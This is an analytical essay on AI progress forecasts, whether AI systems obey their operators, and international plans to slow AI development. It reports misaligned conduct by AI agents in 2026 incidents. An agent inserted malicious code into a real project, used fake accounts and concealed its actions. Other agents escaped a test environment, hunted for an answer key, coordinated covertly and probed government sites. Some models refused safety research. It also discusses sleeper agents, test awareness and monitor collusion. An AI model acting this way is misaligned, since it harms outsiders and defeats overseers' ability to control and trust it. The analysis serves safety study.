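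Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the longest tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same 4.4-month lag would let closed models handle tasks about 21 times as long.

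Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which is faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a poor forecast because open developers may be improving faster partly by copying what the leaders have shown to work. They would have less to copy as they got closer, or if the leaders stopped releasing their best models.

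The leading companies were also close to one another. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on Epoch's index, just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI that tied for first. In early November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than expected from an earlier trend. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own work. Models with similar scores on standard tests can therefore differ considerably in useful ability.

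### Forecasts of when AI could do the work

Opinions about when AGI will arrive changed quickly in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 expected AI agents to take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Broad surveys still gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project, which forecast a milestone in automated coding for mid-2028. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters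 Update Their AI Timelines*.

Much of this difference comes from using different milestones. The institute's definition requires AI to learn even the hardest office jobs, but an intelligence explosion could begin once AI can do AI research. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI research to speed up dramatically in the early 2030s and expect AI to take until 2050 to master the last professions. The survey is therefore better evidence about how long people will keep some economic importance than about how much warning governments will get of a sudden lead. The panel also answered before the models of autumn 2026 existed.

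### How to tell if one developer is pulling away

A record score is weak evidence that one developer is pulling ahead, because the lead changes whenever a company releases a new model. It would be more worrying if the second-best developer took longer each time to catch up, for example two months to match one leading model, five to match the next and nine to match the one after. The gap in ability also needs watching, since it can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

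To tell whether self-improvement caused a developer's faster progress, observers would have to account for computing power. A company that buys twice as many chips may improve its models faster even if its AI has become no better at research. If its models started improving several times faster on roughly the same compute, and those of competitors with similar resources did not, self-improvement would be a much more likely explanation.

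Public scores can't rule out that one company is privately pulling away from the others because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outside auditors would need to know when each internal model reached a fixed set of scores. They could also ask matched groups of researchers to complete similar projects, some with the newest internal model and others with one from six months earlier. The projects would have to include choosing and running experiments as well as writing code. If the newest model made this work ten times faster at one company and only twice as fast at the others, that company would probably be pulling away, even if its public products were no better than anyone else's.

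## Whether AI systems obey the people who run them

A developer that pulls far ahead of its competitors gains power only if its AI follows orders, and that power goes to whoever gives them. If alignment fails, the AI systems may take the power for themselves.

### How better alignment changes the danger

Suppose superintelligence arrives and alignment succeeds with probability *a*. Let *t* be the chance of a machine takeover if alignment fails, and *k* the chance that a few people gain lasting control if it succeeds. Leaving out every other danger, the chance of one or the other is

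(1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *k*.

nonplus's estimate of 23% can serve as *k*, since it assumes that alignment works. With an invented *t* of 50%, raising *a* from 50% to 90% cuts the chance of a machine takeover from 25% to 5%, but raises the chance of rule by a few from about 12% to 21%. The total falls from about 37% to 26%. In this model, better alignment reduces the total whenever *t* is larger than *k*, and laws that restrain the owners of AI make alignment more valuable because they lower *k*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo likewise treats loss of control and concentration of power as separate problems, and worries more about loss of control.

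The table covers four cases, depending on whether AI obeys its owners and whether those owners are checked. Owners are checked if courts, legislators, competitors or their own employees can stop them from misusing AI. Some entries are claims from earlier sections, and others follow from the same arguments.

| | Those who expect machine takeover | Those who expect rule by a few | Those who expect gradual disempowerment | Those who think institutions decide |
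|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI, checked owners | A good outcome that current methods cannot deliver | Coups remain unlikely | People still lose influence as AI replaces them | Shared benefits, if workers and voters keep some power |
| Obedient AI, unchecked owners | People survive under whoever controls the AI | A coup or permanent rule by a few | Citizens lose influence first, and owners may follow | Owners keep most of the gains |
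| Disobedient AI, checked owners | Takeover, unless governments halt development first | Plotters cannot rely on their AI | Competition still replaces people | Accidents that good defences can contain |
| Disobedient AI, unchecked owners | Takeover | A few people seize power and may then lose it to the AI | Citizens and owners both lose influence | Repeated accidents that nobody makes the owners fix |

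Obedience offers no protection against criminals, because an open-weight model that obeys its user will also obey a criminal.

The views compared here differ most over what happens when AI systems disobey owners whose power is checked. MIRI thinks no human institution could contain a misaligned superintelligence, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to catch and repair failures as they occur.

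Obedience can also be partial. Davidson and colleagues want AI that follows its owner's orders but refuses to help with a coup. Such a system would have to recognise a limit and respect it in the middle of a difficult task. Several incidents in 2026 gave direct evidence of how well models do this.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. It lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

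In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

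Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That fault doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it sometimes did the same when it had all the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). It calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

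### Whether better information would have stopped it

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the attack from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

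In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated responses from websites and other tools, so that nothing reached the real internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would cause harm.

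With about four added statements about the victim, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. Yet with all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. It is somewhat reassuring that the model usually obeyed a direct order, but no operator can list every harmful act in advance.

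Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It gave many bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and all the ones they identified favoured continuing the attack. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use, and the model treated this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning helped them finish tasks, whether or not it was sound, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of similar reasoning in an earlier incident and found no single cause.

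Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

### How often models cross the line

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. Each scenario was a security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's other models, it was 8% for the older Opus 4.8 and 1% or less for the three released after Mythos 5.

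An attack rate of zero doesn't always mean a model is unwilling to attack. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Anthropic models' stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

Anthropic built its own exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. In the AISI scenarios, the rates for these two newer models were only 1% and 0.3%. The rates depend heavily on the scenario, so a buyer or regulator can't judge how obedient a model is from a single percentage.

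Anthropic also gave models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 was more prone to leave the sandbox than the other models tested.

### Why suspicion of a test weakens the results

If a model behaves well only when it suspects that someone is testing its conduct, the test will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model has this suspicion in a share *s* of runs and never misbehaves in them. If testers measure an overall misbehaviour rate of *m*, the rate in the remaining runs is

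*m* / (1 − *s*).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of all test runs, suspects a test in 90% of them, and never misbehaves when it suspects one. It then misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If it suspected a test in only 10% of runs, that rate would be about 3.3%. Testers can look separately at runs in which a model writes nothing about a test, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

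In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the later models' improvement came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested.

Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes a website is fake may attack it expecting nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the replies it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

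### Hugging Face and the government websites

The most serious known incident involved agents run by OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that two of its most capable models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, the attack began when a model broke out of its test environment and searched for an answer key. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, that Sam Altman still called it the most severe event OpenAI had seen two months later.

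Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone.

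This coordination is a problem for proposals like Barak's, in which AI systems monitor and contain one another. Those proposals depend on the monitoring systems siding with people rather than with the systems they monitor. The Hugging Face incident shows that nominally separating AI systems is not enough to keep them from cooperating. It doesn't show that monitoring would fail, because the agents were all working on tests and none had been assigned to monitor anyone.

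In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached several American government websites in unexpected ways. They had visited two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and used Census Bureau data. According to Huamani and Burke, OpenAI found that the agents had read only public information on the commission's sites and changed nothing. In *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, Elliott and Huo (2026) describe the access as unauthorised but report the agencies' statement that it exposed no private data.

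Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that on 17 June, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. The data the agents wanted matched a question about school counsellors and bullying in four states, taken from a public test of web research. Other agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian activity to OpenAI, and they found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information.

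In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI was a lack of monitoring.

### How far this is from a takeover

An AI takeover requires systems that keep pursuing power beyond their assigned task. Anthropic looked for signs of this in four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used a stolen credential to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no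 attempts to evade oversight. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

The other incidents were worse in some respects, because Mythos 5 tried to disguise its conduct in the AISI test and the OpenAI agents worked together. But in these incidents too, the agents were trying to solve the exercises they had been given. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns harmful power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion in damage, and no incident reported so far has caused damage near that scale.

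These incidents are also rare in absolute terms. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew of. However, in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anything real. The AISI figure of nine runs in 43 is a better guide to what can happen when a capable model has a hard task, open internet access and no filters. Unlike the public, a developer's own staff sometimes use models under these conditions, and the fear of a secret lead is about this internal use.

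Some evidence also suggests that AI models do not sabotage safety research, a behaviour that matters for takeover. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 appears to sabotage research into its own alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The test found no confirmed case, though two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research.

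Current AI systems don't always obey the people who run them, but no observed case amounts to a takeover. The lack of a takeover is only weak evidence against MIRI's view, because MIRI expects a misaligned system to behave well until it is strong enough to win. But the failures show that developers can't yet make a model respect limits that any employee would take for granted.

That weakness could also help a human plotter. Mythos 5 kept working on its assigned task even when it could answer, if asked, that its actions would hurt an innocent person. Training a model to refuse to help with a coup therefore offers limited protection if the model answers direct questions correctly but doesn't act on those answers during a long operation.

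### Whether outsiders could find a hidden loyalty

Researchers have studied hidden goals by training models to have them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing this when asked. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know what the goal was. The three teams that found it could examine the model's inner workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

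The result suggests that outside audits can work if auditors get enough access. But a secret loyalty might affect almost none of a model's ordinary answers, whereas the hidden goal affected many. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. If a loyalty affected only one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it.

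Auditors can also miss problems that nobody has tried to hide. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 would behave, because it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. When its researchers later examined the model's internal activity, they found only weak evidence that the model's statements about being in a simulation didn't match its internal state. Those researchers had full access and knew which episode to study, whereas auditors looking for a secret loyalty would not know what would trigger it or whom it served.

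Auditors would also depend on the company for access. A chief executive who had planted the loyalty could decide which version of the model and which training records they saw. Auditors would need to obtain the records independently and confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

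## Whether different policies lead to different outcomes

Outside auditors can look for a hidden loyalty only if a company lets them in or a government forces it to. Governments could also ban large training runs, negotiate limits with other countries or sabotage a foreign data centre. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, is the most detailed attempt to work out how such choices would change the future. It compares five responses that an American president could choose in 2029. The team recommends Plan A, a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and verify. In its announcement, the team called Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stressed that it was recommending the plan, not predicting it.

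### Plan A, a slowdown that each side can check

In the scenario, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. The US president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029. China accepts because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie, and because its leaders fear what the United States might do with superintelligence. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat.

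In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two countries begin by finding the AI chips. Companies that have bought chips with the combined computing power of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s declare their purchases and sales. Within a year, the count covers every company with the equivalent of more than about 2,800 H100s. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Developers stop training new models but keep running existing ones, and engineers install devices that would reveal any secret training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most other countries then join the agreement, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

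Research resumes in 2030, but the Consortium slows it whenever it isn't highly confident that the research is safe. Developers must publish almost all their research, but customers' conversations with AI stay private. Publication lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. It also lets outsiders check how developers train their models, which makes it much harder to plant a secret loyalty in one. The Consortium prefers progress from bigger data centres to progress from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm.

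The slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps building data centres during it. The scenario's figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents worldwide during the first count and 60 billion in 2034, more than 200 times as many. If the agreement then failed, the race would restart with all of that compute. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions about the proposal, Larsen (2026) reports that Tom Davidson describes this stock as "dry tinder".

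The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. According to 80,000 Hours, each side could also hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. The switches look more practical, because a Chinese missile strike on Canadian soil would be an attack on a NATO member, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Larsen also mentions limiting the build-up of compute itself.

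By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Companies use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, inside guarded data centres where AI from other developers monitors them. In 2040 regulators are satisfied, and a careful advance towards superintelligence begins. If alignment were still unsolved by then, the pause could continue.

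### Fighting, pausing briefly, racing or stopping

Under Plan B, the US president merges the leading American AI developers into one project under presidential control, sabotages Chinese AI development and uses the time gained to work on safety. The sabotage might be limited to cyberattacks and supply-chain interference, or it might include physical attacks. The team thinks the risk of war is high, and it fears that a government would carry out the sabotage without slowing its own AI development to work on safety.

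In Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, slowing down for at least a month. A version with domestic regulation, which the team calls C+, slows development for at least two months. Both plans require a lead large enough to allow the slowdown. *AI 2027* predicted that the top developers would be three to nine months apart, but Hamamoto reports that the actual gap was about zero to two months.

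Plan D is to race at nearly full speed and spend as little as 1% of resources on safety. Plan S is to halt development of the most advanced AI for at least a few years. Governments would track most chips and ban research into better algorithms, while people would keep using existing models.

The team thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but objects that a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then restart with less alignment research completed, because researchers would have had only older systems to study. Nate Soares of MIRI draws the opposite conclusion because he expects people who study alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers and press on regardless. In the reaction Mowshowitz quotes, Soares values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

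### What one forecaster's estimates imply

Eli Lifland, one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, estimated how Plans A to D would turn out if the United States attempted each from early 2029. The table gives his median estimates from the supplement *Comparing Possible Plans*, as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeoff" is the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. The fifth column divides the fourth by the third and is not Lifland's. The last column gives the range of estimates from five team members, including Lifland.

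| Plan | Takeoff | No misaligned takeover | Great future | Great future if there is no misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% | 8–25% |
| C without it | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10–20% |
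| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25–50% |

The division assumes that a future under misaligned AI can't be great. On that assumption, switching from the race to Plan A makes people 2.9 times as likely to avoid a takeover, but only 1.5 times as likely to reach a great future if they do avoid one. If Plan A improved only the chance of avoiding a takeover, the overall chance of a great future would rise from 10% to about 29% (72% × 40%). If it improved only the chance of a great future once a takeover is avoided, the overall chance would rise to about 15% (25% × 58%). In this forecast, policy therefore does more to prevent a takeover than to improve what people do if they stay in control.

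Lifland's two figures imply that in 30 of every 100 attempts at Plan A, people would avoid a misaligned takeover but not reach a great future. Those cases could include dictatorships, wars and merely disappointing futures, and the figures don't distinguish between them.

Lifland favours Plan A mainly because it gives safety research far more time and resources. He expects it to get about 200 researcher-years under the race, and a million under Plan A with 200,000 times as much compute. Yet by his estimate, the chance of avoiding takeover rises less than threefold. Either he expects much of the extra work to bring little benefit, or he thinks the plan could fail in ways that research can't fix.

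Domestic regulation adds only five percentage points to Plan C in each of the two outcome columns, and an agreement with China accounts for most of the remaining improvement. Kokotajlo nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones.

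A strict domestic law might also do more than the table suggests. Larsen gives the team's estimate that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo has proposed that leading companies cut the share of compute they spend on AI research from about half to about 10%. If the same relationship holds for a fivefold cut, the explosion would slow by a factor of

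6^(log₁₀ 5) ≈ 3.5.

A one-year explosion would then take about three and a half years, over twice as long as the takeoff Lifland expects from Plan C with regulation. This assumes that companies obey the limit and that no foreign developer uses the time to overtake them.

None of this helps unless a government acts, and all five forecasters consider the race the most likely path. For Plan A or something like it, 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range of 5–20%. By Lifland's figures, a campaign that moved ten percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of a great future by

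0.10 × (42% − 10%) = 3.2 percentage points.

### Why the estimates cannot prove that institutions decide

No government has tried any of these plans, so Lifland could not base his estimates on observed outcomes. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He also helped write the plan he rates highest. His colleagues' estimates are a weak check on his, because they worked on the same scenario and share many of its assumptions.

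Even so, they disagree about how much policy matters, mainly because they disagree about how likely takeover is without good policy. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A are similar, from 70% to 81%, but under the race Kokotajlo gives 10% and Ryan Greenblatt 55%. Choosing Plan A over the race would therefore raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points according to Kokotajlo, and by at most 26 according to Greenblatt. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of estimates define the plans slightly differently.

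A policy's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the conditions that led to its adoption. Governments able to negotiate Plan A would probably have more competent officials, or clearer evidence of danger, than governments that race. Some of the difference between 72% and 25% may come from those advantages. Doctors face the same problem when the patients who follow a treatment were healthier to begin with. They can address it with a randomised trial, which isn't possible for treaties between superpowers.

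If we accept the estimates anyway, they support the weak form of the institutional claim and count against the strong one. The estimated chance that misaligned AI takes over is 28% under the best plan in the table and 75% in a race.

### A treaty, a threat or a shared laboratory

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an agreement for a halt similar to Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one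 example of such an agreement.

The draft and Plan A differ sharply over research. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the compute that a dangerous AI needs falls as algorithms improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that they improve threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a developer could match today's result with about 1/59,000 of the compute, and a fixed limit on training compute would permit far more dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore ban the research that leads towards superintelligence. Under Plan A, governments publish nearly all research and try to steer it away from better algorithms. Publication makes it harder to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, but it also lets anyone with hidden chips use the results.

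In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that major powers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI without a treaty. If one power tried to gain such dominance, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Each power expects this and so holds back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

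An intelligence explosion, however, might look from outside like an ordinary busy data centre, whereas a missile launch is visible within minutes. A government would have to guess how far its rival had got, and could strike needlessly or too late. Plan A reduces the guesswork because inspectors are already inside the data centres, and the parties agree in advance on what they may destroy. But the threat of sabotage could help bring about such an agreement, since a developer that expects an attack has less to gain from racing.

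Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three possible endgames for AI, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relies on a report in *The Information*. In one, an international agency inspects all leading developers and audits models before release. In another, the developers pool their research in a joint laboratory that supplies models to member countries, an idea Altman credits to Demis Hassabis. In the third, one developer's AI improves itself, and the developer gains enough economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals depend on.

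Altman reportedly favours the inspection agency and called the third endgame "terrible", but he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. A company can sincerely want an agency and still race until one exists, which is why the plans in *AI 2040* begin with a president rather than a chief executive. Altman appears to accept this, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he wants governments to have the tools for slowing AI and to decide whether to use them. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition asking Washington to help create such tools.

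### What nuclear controls achieved

Governments have faced a similar choice between shared ownership and inspection. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

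Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, identifies a comparable bargaining problem in Plan A. China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring devices wouldn't resolve this, because the two sides would be arguing about relative power.

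Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the United States and China both have an interest in preventing AI from acting against its creators' intentions. But many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military value, and neither country will readily give those up. An agreement that dealt only with loss of control might therefore be easier to reach than one that also restricted AI weapons. Unofficial talks have laid some groundwork. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security research, has held 14 rounds on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

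After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them, but it owns no bombs or uranium mines. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections don't fully explain this, because many countries relied on an ally's weapons or never wanted their own.

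The inspectors also missed a large secret programme in Iraq, where they had visited only the sites that the government declared. They discovered its extent after the 1991 Gulf War, and a 1997 protocol gave them wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency would need the right to search for undeclared data centres from the start. It might also have to begin work much sooner than the nuclear agency, which was founded eleven years after Baruch's speech. The treaty that obliges most countries to accept nuclear inspections took effect only in 1970.

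### Whether rivals would cheat

Chips are easier to trace than software. A handful of factories make the advanced ones, a single Dutch company makes the machines that the most advanced factories need, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about four million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cheating government would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

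This may be too optimistic. Suppose that, without an agreement, a leading company would have used 10% of the world's AI compute for research and completed an intelligence explosion in one year. A secret project with 1.5% would have about a seventh as much, so by the team's own rule for how compute affects speed, its explosion would take a little over four years. Secrecy would slow it further, because the project couldn't recruit openly or easily replace broken chips, though it could read everyone else's published research. Larsen acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain about them.

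The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win in its scenario below 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. That depends on the stakes. If a project wins with probability *p*, brings a gain *G* when it wins and costs *L* when it fails, cheating pays on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

At a 10% chance of success, a government would cheat if it valued victory at more than nine times the loss from failure, *L*. A ruler who hoped to dominate the world might value victory that highly. Mutually assured compute destruction helps deter cheating by raising *L*, since a government caught cheating would lose its own data centres.

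A reader of the team's blog objected that China would benefit from cheating whatever happened, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by complying too. A secret project would add a small chance of victory and a risk of destroying the agreement that slowed the United States.

### Whether the agreement would last

Arms-control agreements often fail before they achieve their purpose. Astral Codex Ten points out that START and its successor, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the successor treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in force for little more than two years before the United States withdrew. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, but this did not save the agreement because the American president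 objected to its terms.

Plan A would have to last from 2029 to 2040, through American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Lifland estimates a 35–40% risk that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If the risk stayed the same for the next five years, the deal would have a 58–64% chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.65² to 1 − 0.60²), before Plan A was finished. He thinks better AI might help governments stabilise the agreement, in which case the risk would fall over time.

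A temporary agreement could still be useful, because three years of slower development would give researchers more time, which might be enough if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. However, the next race could be faster. Destroying the new data centres would remove the extra compute, but both sides would keep what they had learned about building AI. Plan A is therefore only partly reversible, and becomes less so with every improvement in algorithms that developers publish.

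Alexander wants the agreement to achieve its aims within a decade or two. During a longer pause, dangerous AI could become trainable on ordinary academic hardware, and no government could then be sure of finding every project. Supporters of a halt can reply that a deadline pushes regulators to approve systems before anyone understands them. The choice depends on whether diplomacy or alignment is more likely to fail first, and the nuclear record offers evidence only about diplomacy.

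### Whether the enforcers would become the danger

Any body strong enough to stop a superintelligence project could also abuse that strength. Scher and colleagues list authoritarianism among the risks of the agreement they propose. A ban on research increases this risk more than a limit on data centres does, because officials would have to watch what scientists study and share as well as what companies build.

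The joint laboratory is the more dangerous of Altman's two cooperative endgames in this respect. In Larsen's version, governments would keep every other project well behind the laboratory, so whoever controlled it would control the world's best AI. An inspection agency would have no such systems of its own, although a corrupt one could let a favoured developer pull ahead.

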